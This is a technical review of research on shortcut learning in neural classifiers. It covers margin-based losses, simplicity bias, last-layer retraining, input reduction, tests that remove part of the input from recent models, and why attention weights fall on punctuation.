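In a typical draw, the smallest training margin is about 1. The model's squared norm is roughly 0.06 (about 0.026 from the spurious feature and 0.033 from the noise), compared with 1 for a model that uses only the core feature. Raising all the weights by a tenth brings the margin up to at least 1 in most draws where it would otherwise fall short, and increases the squared norm to about 0.07. The model has memorised the noise in the minority training samples, which doesn't help it classify new minority samples, and it gets practically all of them wrong.

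The true minimum-norm solution has an even smaller norm, because it can also use noise to help with the majority samples. It gives the core feature a small weight, which in this setup always equals the squared norm of the whole solution. If weights like those above are enough, the core feature's weight is at most about 0.06.

Puli and colleagues prove more generally that the spurious feature contributes more than the core feature to the minimum-norm solution's score if the minority is less than a tenth of the samples and both the number of dimensions and the factor multiplying z are large enough. Accuracy on new minority samples is then at most 50%. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training samples, when people usually worry less about memorisation.

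However, the theorem may not cover the experiment. It requires the number of dimensions to be at least a constant times k log(3n), where k is the number of minority samples and n is the total number of samples. In the experiment, k log(3n) is about 800, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant. The simple recipe above also fails with 298 noise dimensions, because the chance overlaps are too large. Training must have produced a less tidy combination, but the model shows the same pattern of perfect training accuracy and poor accuracy on new minority samples.

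### Training for equal margins

A model that uses only the core feature has the same margin on every sample, while one that depends on the spurious feature tends to have larger margins in the majority group. Puli and colleagues therefore looked for losses that favour equal margins. They prove that in their linear task, when there are fewer dimensions than samples, a model with exactly equal margins on all training samples must use only the core feature. Each sample adds one equation that the weights must satisfy, and with more equations than weights, there is only one solution.

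They propose four losses that fall as the margin rises to some threshold and then increase again. The simplest adds a penalty on large scores:

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin)) + λ f(x)²

With λ = 0.1, for example, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18, so the model can't keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident about the majority. Pezeshki and others had already proposed this penalty for other reasons, but Puli and colleagues argue that equal margins explain why it works here.

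They tested the losses on three standard datasets. Waterbirds has pictures of land and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. CelebA has photographs of celebrities labelled by whether they are blond, which is correlated with gender. CivilComments has online comments labelled by whether they are toxic, which is correlated with mentions of demographic groups. The table shows *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where it does worst.

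| Training loss | Group labels used for tuning? | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Four margin losses | Yes | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Ordinary log loss | No | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Four margin losses | No | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Each average comes from only two runs, and results with the ordinary loss varied a lot between runs on CelebA. But all four losses improved the average on all three datasets, which supports the margin explanation. The best models still misclassified about a fifth of the worst group, so unequal margins are probably not the only cause in real networks. The argument also assumes that some feature determines every label, and Puli and colleagues note that some comments in CivilComments are ambiguous.

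Training settings also matter. On CelebA, adjusting the *learning rate* (the size of the steps) and the penalty on large weights changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think large values of both make training too unstable to maximise margins. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also reports that large steps help in tasks where the core feature is perfect but harder to learn.

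Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that adding random noise to pictures of coloured digits made a network rely more on colour, even though the noise contained no information about the label. This is consistent with the idea that noise makes exceptions easier to memorise, but their experiment does not test that explanation. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour.

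### Simple features come first

In Puli and colleagues' example, both features are equally simple because each is a single number. In practice, the spurious feature is often simpler. A classifier can detect an exclamation mark without considering the words around it, but it has to combine "not" and "great" to understand "not great". Networks tend to rely on simple features even when more complex ones would predict the label better, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. As expected, the network in Li and colleagues' coloured-digit experiment quickly learned to use colour and only later came to depend mainly on shape.

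Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) partly answer this objection in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. They prove that when a two-layer network starts with very small weights, the neurons that matter cluster around a few directions early in training, however many neurons there are. They also show that, for one family of datasets, the bias gets stronger later in training. This second result assumes that a four-neuron network converges in a certain way, which they checked by experiment.

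LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, track how a model learns a simple feature and a complex one during training. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The complex feature is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which makes the label positive if they differ and negative if they are the same. Neither number alone predicts the label. The four review sentences built from "not", "great" and "disappointing" have the same structure when all four are equally common. The simple feature is the third number, which is spurious but matches the label in most cases. The remaining numbers are random.

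The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The second layer combines the neurons' outputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the training into three phases:

- In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the spurious feature comes to have the same sign as the neuron's output weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
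- The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar rate, but the initial push they receive is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions depend almost entirely on the spurious feature.
- In the third and longest phase, the network is already confident about the majority, so those examples contribute little to further learning. The spurious weights grow more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

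The main theorem shows that, as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, even when the network trains on about as many examples as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a spurious feature. Unlike Puli and colleagues' model, this network trains on new examples at every step, so it can't lower its loss by memorising the minority.

The theorem requires the minority's share of the data, λ, to be much smaller than 1/log(d), so the share must shrink toward zero as d grows. With a fixed share such as 10%, the spurious weights eventually stop growing because mistakes on the minority add too much to the loss. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a large enough minority, some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, though it still had separate neurons for the spurious feature.

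LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary, but they also derive a formula for the time at which XOR overtakes the spurious feature in a single idealised neuron. If the neuron's XOR weight starts at 0.01, the formula gives about 13 units of time for a 10% minority, 59 for 1% and 404 for 0.1%. When the minority is rare, a network could therefore depend on the spurious feature for a very long time, even if it would eventually learn the core feature.

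Li and colleagues are more optimistic about SGD. They prove that full-batch gradient descent mainly trains the spurious part of a network, while small-batch SGD mainly trains the core part. But they assume that separate core and spurious parts already exist early in training, and LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the core part may hardly develop if the minority is small enough.

### Predictivity and availability

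Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that affect which feature a network uses. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. They created datasets with one core and one spurious feature and varied both properties. They measured bias by comparing each network's reliance on the spurious feature with the statistically best classifier's, because some reliance can be justified when both features carry information.

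When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one that was easier to extract. If the spurious feature was easy enough to extract, they relied more on it even when the other feature was more predictive. This bias was greater in deeper networks.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide two-layer networks, using several approximations. A feature's influence depends on the product of its availability and a number that increases with its predictivity. That number is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 0.52 for one that is right 70% of the time. By this rule, the less predictive feature has more influence once it is more than about 2.4 times as available as the other.

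Hermann and colleagues varied availability in images by changing how much space a feature took up. A network trained on pictures of a circle and a square relied more on the larger shape, even when the other was more predictive. On Waterbirds pictures where bird and background conflicted, accuracy rose when the researchers removed patches of the background or its colour. The effect of size may explain why backgrounds are such common shortcuts, since a background usually fills more of the picture than the object does. In text, punctuation and common words are probably highly available because a model can recognise them without any context, though Hermann and colleagues did not test this.

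Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models were almost unbiased, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues' result. The difference probably comes from the data. In Hermann and colleagues' datasets, the classes overlap and there is no separate noise that a linear model could use to memorise exceptions, so it can't reduce its loss to zero. Its best weights are then finite, and if a feature becomes ten times larger, a weight ten times smaller compensates. In Puli and colleagues' data, many solutions can bring the loss towards zero, and which one training reaches depends on the size of their weights.

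### How spurious words come to resemble opinion words

Most text classifiers start from a pretrained language model, which represents words as lists of numbers called *embeddings*. Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examines how fine-tuning, or further training, on biased data changes these embeddings.

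The experiment used Amazon reviews selected so that "book" was associated with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" in RoBERTa included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "wasted", while the neighbours of "book" included "perfect" and "remarkable". A similar change occurred without deliberate selection in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the neighbours of "spielberg" changed from other surnames to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable".

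The study measured this drift by how much the predicted sentiment of a word's 100 nearest neighbours changed. The score for "movie" was 67.4 after biased training and 0.09 after unbiased training. For "film", which has nearly the same meaning but had no planted link with the label, it was 0.03 in both cases. The model had therefore linked the label to "movie" but not to "film".

The biased model was 95.7% accurate on a test set with the same bias, but 53.3% accurate on unbiased reviews that contained at least one of the two words. A model trained on unbiased data was 95.6% accurate on those reviews. When the researchers penalised changes to RoBERTa's parameters during biased training, the score for "movie" fell to 4.8 and accuracy on the unbiased reviews rose to 91.3%.

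The drift may be the shortcut itself, as it appears in the model's representations, rather than its cause. The embeddings came from the model's last layer, just before it chooses a label. If a model predicts "negative" when it sees "movie", the word's representation there has to resemble those of other negative words in some way. The penalty doesn't establish that the drift causes the shortcut either, because it restricts everything the model learns.

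### Where shortcuts sit in a network

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a planted shortcut through GPT-2, a language model they trained to classify film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. When only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the "negative" name reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%, and the "positive" name reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 69.9% to 33.4%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong name.

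To find the parts responsible, they ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name, then copied one component's output from the second run into the first. If the prediction changed a lot, that component was important. The first processing layer after the initial attention step added information about the name. A few *attention heads* (the units that move information between words) in the last layers then used this information to push the prediction towards a label. Putting only this pathway's signals for the "negative" name into a review with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the accuracy drop on positive reviews, so other parts of the model must account for the rest.

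In image models, shortcuts seem to be more spread out. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks, then trained some blocks on clean data and others on data with a planted shortcut. No single block accounted for the whole effect. Earlier blocks mostly encoded the spurious feature, while later ones mostly lost information about the core feature.

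Their results also show how much depends on the last block, a single linear layer that turns the network's features into a label. Training this layer on clean data and everything before it on biased data removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors in fine-tuned networks with a strong shortcut. When only the last layer learned from biased data, it usually caused almost no extra errors, although on CelebA it accounted for up to 17.5% of them.

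### Last-layer retraining

A network that relies on a shortcut may therefore still contain much of what it needs to use the core feature. Last-layer retraining tests this directly. Researchers train a network normally, freeze everything except the last layer, and train a new last layer on held-out examples. In the original version, *deep feature reweighting*, those examples include equal numbers from every group. The new layer can only assign weights to features that the network already computes, so if accuracy on the minority group rises, the network must already have contained information about the core feature in a form that a linear layer could use.

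Retraining the last layer on new examples often raises accuracy on the minority group, sometimes even when those examples come from the same unbalanced source as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining helped a lot when the new examples had better group balance than the original training data, but did not help when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that normal training makes the features of examples with the same label almost identical and that new examples avoid this problem. Variants that seemed to work without group labels mostly worked by balancing the groups indirectly.

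This fits the view that the original last layer gives the core feature too little weight because fitting the training data depends too little on that feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations had separate core and spurious neurons, which suggests that a new last layer could work by relying more on the core neurons.

But the features that reach the last layer may already be damaged. In the Amazon experiment, retraining the last layer on unbiased reviews raised accuracy from 53.3% to as much as 88.9%, still short of the 95.6% for a model trained entirely on unbiased data. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that features from earlier layers are often far more useful than last-layer features on out-of-distribution data. Classifiers built on these earlier features without any out-of-distribution training data often did about as well as last-layer retraining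 that used such data.

Last-layer retraining can therefore fail either because information about the core feature exists only in an earlier layer or because it is missing from the network altogether, as LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem predicts when the minority is small enough.

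## Predictions that survive when only meaningless fragments remain

If a network relies mainly on a simple spurious feature, its prediction should stay the same when we remove nearly everything else from the input. Feng and colleagues tested this with *input reduction*, which keeps deleting the words with the lowest importance scores as long as the prediction doesn't change. Most explanation methods instead show the words with the highest scores.

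### Deleting the least important word

The basic algorithm has three steps:

1. Record the model's prediction on the full input.
2. Score every remaining word and delete the one with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on what is left. If the prediction is the same, return to step 2. Otherwise, put the last word back and stop.

The scores come from the gradient approximation described in the first section. The method does not use the correct label. The model is as accurate on the reduced inputs as on the originals because no prediction changes.

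Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can miss a shorter fragment that also preserves the prediction. Feng and colleagues therefore added *beam search*, which can delete any of the five lowest-scoring words and continues reducing several versions of the input at once.

They tried this on three tasks, shortening only one part of each input. In SQuAD, where a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a passage, they shortened the question. In SNLI they shortened the hypothesis but not the premise, and in VQA they shortened the question about a picture.

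In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. On average, input reduction shortened questions to 2.27 words in SQuAD and 2.30 in VQA, and hypotheses to 1.50 words in SNLI.

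Another example shows how the model's confidence changed as words were deleted from the question one at a time. The passage says where two American football teams practised, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The first word deleted was "Broncos", the only word that identifies the team. Confidence stayed around 0.9 through five deletions and fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 only at the sixth, which removed "Where". The answer apparently depended on the question asking for a place, but hardly at all on which team it was about.

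Feng and colleagues tested whether people could use the fragments, on 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions. Workers also chose between each reduced version and a randomly shortened version of the same length. The SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

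| Task | People, full input | People, reduced input | Preferred the reduced version to a random cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

People mostly could not tell the fragments from random cuts, but "meaningless" describes the SQuAD and entailment fragments better than the others. Workers still recognised 60.60% of the contradictions, either because some fragments kept useful words or because people tend to choose "contradiction" when a hypothesis makes no sense.

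### Overconfidence, a dataset pattern, or the part left intact

Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. Training with the log loss rewards confident answers on real examples but doesn't teach a model to be unsure about a question that consists only of "did". On this account, the fragment carries no information, and the model's confidence on it is a poor guide to its uncertainty. Versions of the SQuAD model saved after each pass through the data gave similar results, so stopping training earlier did not help.

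The fragment could also be a real clue in the dataset, as "sleeping" is for contradiction in SNLI. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced hypotheses to a second SNLI model with a different design, its predictions matched the first model's 81.3% of the time. That much agreement would be surprising if each model's answers to fragments were arbitrary, although two models trained on the same data could share a flaw.

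A third possibility is that the intact passage determines the answer. The passage about Tesla contains only a few phrases that look like answers, and a model might pick the most likely one whatever the question. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated input reduction with newer models, including BERT. They report that the most common reduced question in SQuAD was an empty one, at 40%. This figure is hard to reconcile with their results for random cuts. Cutting a question to zero words at random also leaves it empty, so BERT should have kept its original answers on that 40%. Those answers alone would give an overall F1 of roughly 35, but BERT scored 26.4 on the random cuts.

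The intact part of the input can't explain every case. One SNLI premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street. Reducing the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" left only "dancing", which the premise supports, yet the model still predicted contradiction with 0.706 confidence. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the model receives no second text or picture.

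Longpre and colleagues think that neither overconfidence nor a dataset's own biases explain the fragments well. Pretrained models like BERT usually have more accurate confidence estimates than older ones, but their fragments were just as short. The fragments also worked across datasets. A BERT model trained on questions about news articles had an F1 of 78.2 on full SQuAD questions, 61.3 on fragments produced with a SQuAD model, and 22.8 on questions cut at random. The researchers suggest that the fragments contain useful signals that people can't interpret.

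The argument against dataset patterns as an explanation is weaker than it looks, because the answers in all of the datasets are phrases from a passage, so the datasets may share the same shortcuts. The argument against overconfidence is also incomplete, because a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions can still be badly calibrated on one-word ones. BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85% of SQuAD cases.

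### Training a new network on the fragments

To tell whether a network's predictions on fragments come from overconfidence or from a pattern in the dataset, one can train a new network on fragments alone and test it on fragments of held-out examples. The new network should do well if the fragments contain a pattern that runs through the dataset, and poorly if they only trigger misplaced confidence in the original network.

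Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran this test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose loss reduced a network's confidence least, until 5% of the picture remained, or about 51 pixels. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these fragments averaged 19.2%, where guessing would give 10%. The results for one type of network, ResNet20, were very different:

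| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |

Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a model finds strong evidence of a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They conclude that these pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, which networks can learn instead of the objects themselves.

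But the positions of the selected pixels can also reveal the original network's prediction, because that network processed each whole test picture before the procedure chose which pixels to keep. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this problem with other ways of selecting pixels. A network trained only on maps showing which pixels a method had selected, with no colours or brightness, reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

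Carter and colleagues' own results support this. A ResNet20 trained on fragments selected with the more accurate ResNet18 scored 94.9%, while one trained on full pictures scored 92.5%. Removing 95% of a picture shouldn't make it easier to classify, so the improvement probably comes from information about ResNet18's predictions contained in the choice of pixels.

The random fragments avoid this problem because no network chose them, and 50.3% is still five times the accuracy of random guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, new networks scored 71.4% on a selected 10% of the pixels and 64.5% on a random 10%. These scores are good evidence that a few scattered pixels can predict the class. They don't show that the signal is spurious, because a random tenth of a large photograph may still show the object, and Carter and colleagues did not test people on these images.

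General overconfidence seems to explain only part of the effect. When Carter and colleagues adjusted ResNet18's confidence to match its accuracy more closely, the share of a picture needed for 99% confidence rose from 2.5% to 3.5%. But some fragments seem specific to one network. A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own fragments correctly, while a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, classified 25.8% of them correctly. The retraining test is therefore evidence of a pattern in the dataset, but weaker evidence than the matching scores of 92.5% suggest. The hypothesis-only classifiers described earlier are a cleaner test for text, because no model selects the words.

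### Penalising confidence on fragments

If the problem is that training never teaches a model to be unsure about fragments, the obvious repair is to teach it. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the training examples, then fine-tuned each model to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum covers ordinary examples x with correct labels y, and the second covers the reduced examples x̃. H is the *entropy* of the model's predicted probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. With three labels, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.11, and three equal probabilities have the maximum of about 1.10. The number λ sets the weight of the second sum.

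| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fragment length before | Fragment length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 | 78.03 | 2.27 words | 4.97 words |
| SNLI | 85.71% | 85.72% | 1.50 words | 2.20 words |
| VQA | 61.61% | 61.54% | 2.30 words | 2.87 words |

The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's F1 on the SQuAD fragments rose from 31.72 to 51.61, still far below their 80.58 on full questions. Fine-tuning on random cuts of the same lengths did not produce this improvement, so the choice of fragments mattered.

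The penalty makes the models less confident on a kind of input that almost never occurs in practice. It doesn't change the training data, so a word that predicts the label in SNLI still does, and we can't tell from the unchanged accuracy whether a model relies less on such words. Longpre and colleagues checked this on other data by applying a similar penalty to BERT. Its fragments became easier for people to use, but average F1 fell by 2.7 points across 12 out-of-domain datasets and by 0.6 on questions with deliberately misleading passages. The effect varied between training sets, and the model trained on SQuAD improved by 3.1 points on the misleading passages. More readable fragments are therefore not evidence that a model is more reliable, though they are more plausible as explanations.

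Even before the penalty, the fragment proves only that "did", together with the passage, was enough for the model to produce the answer. The model may have relied on other words when it had the whole question, because those might have been enough too.

### Newer models with part of the input missing

A method related to input reduction shortens the prompts given to large language models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that deleting an average of 65.3% of the characters from prompts with worked examples, and up to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, preserved the content of the output. Such prompts are repetitive, so the remaining text may still be meaningful.

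Most recent tests instead remove a whole part of the input. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. This measure exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its accuracy above that level.

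Pooling several models makes it more likely that at least one answers correctly by luck. For 2,190 of 4,751 image questions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. If five models guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 76% of the time.

Question format makes a large difference. On the mostly open-ended tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the image or video. Six open-weight models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) answered 40–69% of the basic questions with the image and 5–9% without it. On *CL-bench Life* (2026), GPT-5.4 dropped from 19.3% to 1.7% when it was given only the final request, without the background material.

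Models score much higher without the image when they can choose from a few answers. Their scores ranged from 49% to 60% in *HumanVQA* (2026), compared with 57–94% with the image. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA scored 94% with the image and 50% without it, when it gave the negative answer every time. The pattern is similar for text questions when the passage is removed. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four OLMo models could answer only 2–6% of SQuAD 1.1 questions without the passage, but 36–61% of the yes/no questions in BoolQ.

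Some of these benchmarks clearly contain patterns that reveal the answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This repeats the retraining test, except that no network chooses which evidence to keep. The wording of the questions and options therefore predicts the answers, although, as with SNLI, other models may not rely on it when they have the full input.

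Newer models still answer without the information they need. Asadi and colleagues asked models about images that they had not supplied, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a test closer to the example of the missing "Broncos". GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were given language puzzles, each missing one essential example, and were told to abstain if they lacked information. They almost never abstained.

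The prompt also affects the result. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. A benchmark designer who screens questions with such a prompt may underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

A correct answer to a partial input can also come from skill. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options without the question. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions. The written reasoning of three of the models included some shallow tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, compared the options or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, the questions they proposed matched the real question's meaning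 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% of the time when they answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as soft evidence, since it may not reflect how the models chose.

One question asked what could best demonstrate a heat-releasing reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" without seeing the question, because the other options belonged in a kitchen. To check this explanation, researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, and the model chose the glass bottle.

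## Why attention weights land on stop words and punctuation

Attention weights take much less computation to obtain than the fragments from input reduction, but the words they highlight can look just as strange. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a classifier on Yelp reviews and found that 28.6% of its attention went to punctuation, which made up only 11.0% of the *tokens* (the words and punctuation marks that the model processes).

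A large attention weight on a full stop can arise in at least four ways, and the full stop itself is the reason for the model's answer in only one of them.

### From weights to highlighted words

According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), most of the debate about attention as an explanation concerns simple text classifiers with a single attention layer. These classifiers use an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers called its *hidden state*. Many read the text in both directions and join the two hidden states at each word.

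The attention layer gives the state h_t at each position t a score e_t. It then converts the scores into weights and adds up the weighted states:

α_t = exp(e_t) / Σ exp(e_k)

c = Σ α_t h_t

The first step, *softmax*, makes every weight positive and scales the weights to sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The final layer predicts the label only from c.

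α_t can be read as the importance of word t only if the vector at each position represents the word there, the pattern of weights carries no information of its own, and the vectors are about equally long. Under these assumptions, a word with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to c, and a word with a weight of 0.67 supplies about two-thirds of it. Trained networks can violate all three assumptions. If the assumptions do hold and "the" still gets a high weight, the model may really be using that word.

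### The vector at a full stop may describe the whole review

When an LSTM reaches the full stop in "The food was cold and the waiter was rude.", its hidden state depends on every word of the sentence. A large attention weight on the full stop may therefore mean the model is using a summary of the complaint. If so, highlighting the full stop shows where the model stores the evidence, and a reader can easily mistake the full stop for the evidence itself.

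*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) showed that a classifier's output can stay the same when its attention weights highlight a different word. Jain and Wallace trained bidirectional LSTM classifiers, then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". They found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

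Jain and Wallace also ranked the words in each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for the LSTM and about 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the averages were roughly 0.1 and 0.65. They suspect that the LSTM's rankings agree less because each of its states can depend on every word in the text.

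Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the states are with *conicity*, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all m states in the text:

conicity = (1/m) Σ cos(h_t, mean state)

Conicity is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the LSTM models, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

Averaging the states preserves what they have in common and shrinks the rest, so the shared part can dominate c even at the Yelp value of 0.53, which corresponds to an angle of about 58 degrees from the mean. Suppose 20 states of length 1 share a component of length 0.53 and otherwise point in unrelated directions. If they all get equal weight, the shared component of c still has length 0.53, while the rest shrinks from 0.85 to about 0.19. Moderate changes to the weights then have little effect on c. The rest shrinks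 less if one position gets nearly all the weight.

Conicity is only indirect evidence that the state at a full stop contains a summary. The shared component could be the same in every review, and would then carry no information about the label. Mohankumar and colleagues offer the summary only as a possible reason for the attention to punctuation.

They then trained a *diversity LSTM*, which adds a penalty proportional to conicity to the training loss. This doesn't require people to highlight the important words. Conicity on Yelp fell from 0.53 to 0.06, and the share of attention on punctuation fell sharply on all three datasets where it had been highest:

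| Dataset | Punctuation's share of tokens | Share of attention, ordinary LSTM | Share of attention, diversity LSTM | Accuracy, ordinary to diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 11.0% | 28.6% | 3.1% | 95.6% to 95.4% |
| Amazon | 10.5% | 34.0% | 13.8% | 93.7% to 92.9% |
| Quora question pairs | 11.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% | 78.7% to 78.4% |

The loss of accuracy was larger on some other datasets, including a drop from 63.1% to 58.2% on questions about CNN articles.

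Shuffling the weights changed the diversity LSTM's output much more than the ordinary LSTM's. Mohankumar and colleagues also erased hidden states one by one, starting with the one with the most attention. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM kept its prediction until they had erased a large fraction of the states, while the diversity LSTM changed its prediction much sooner. Both results suggest that the diversity LSTM's weights are more faithful. They are also more plausible. In a study with 15 computer science graduates, the majority preferred the diversity LSTM's highlighting for 72.3% of the Yelp examples.

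However, the diversity LSTM is a different model, so its highlighting doesn't explain what the ordinary one did. The diversity LSTM's accuracy shows that a classifier can do well on Yelp while putting little attention weight on punctuation, but the ordinary LSTM may still have used punctuation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object to changing the weights of a finished model. The attention layer is trained together with the rest of the network, so weights an experimenter picks separately for each text may not correspond to any model that training could produce. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. When they trained models to produce very different weights across a whole dataset, the weights differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had found for single texts.

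This objection is a strong reason not to treat the alternative weights as rival explanations. It is weaker against the shuffling test. If shuffling the weights barely changes the output, the final layer must be insensitive to where the weight falls, even if training would never produce the shuffled weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether attention was useful by training models that had to give every position equal weight. The F1 score fell only from 96.4 to 96.0 on a set of news articles and from 90.2 to 87.9 on IMDB, but from 77.5 to 70.6 on hospital records labelled for diabetes. They concluded that the news articles were a poor test case, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Equal weights may work so well on news because each hidden state mixes information from several positions, or because words about the topic occur throughout a news article.

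More direct evidence of summaries at punctuation marks comes from *transformers*, the architecture behind BERT and most current language models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in the internal vectors of GPT-2 and Pythia models that tracks whether text is positive or negative. Removing the component along this direction at every position eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy on sentences from film reviews, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. A comma expresses no opinion, so the model must have copied this information from other words.

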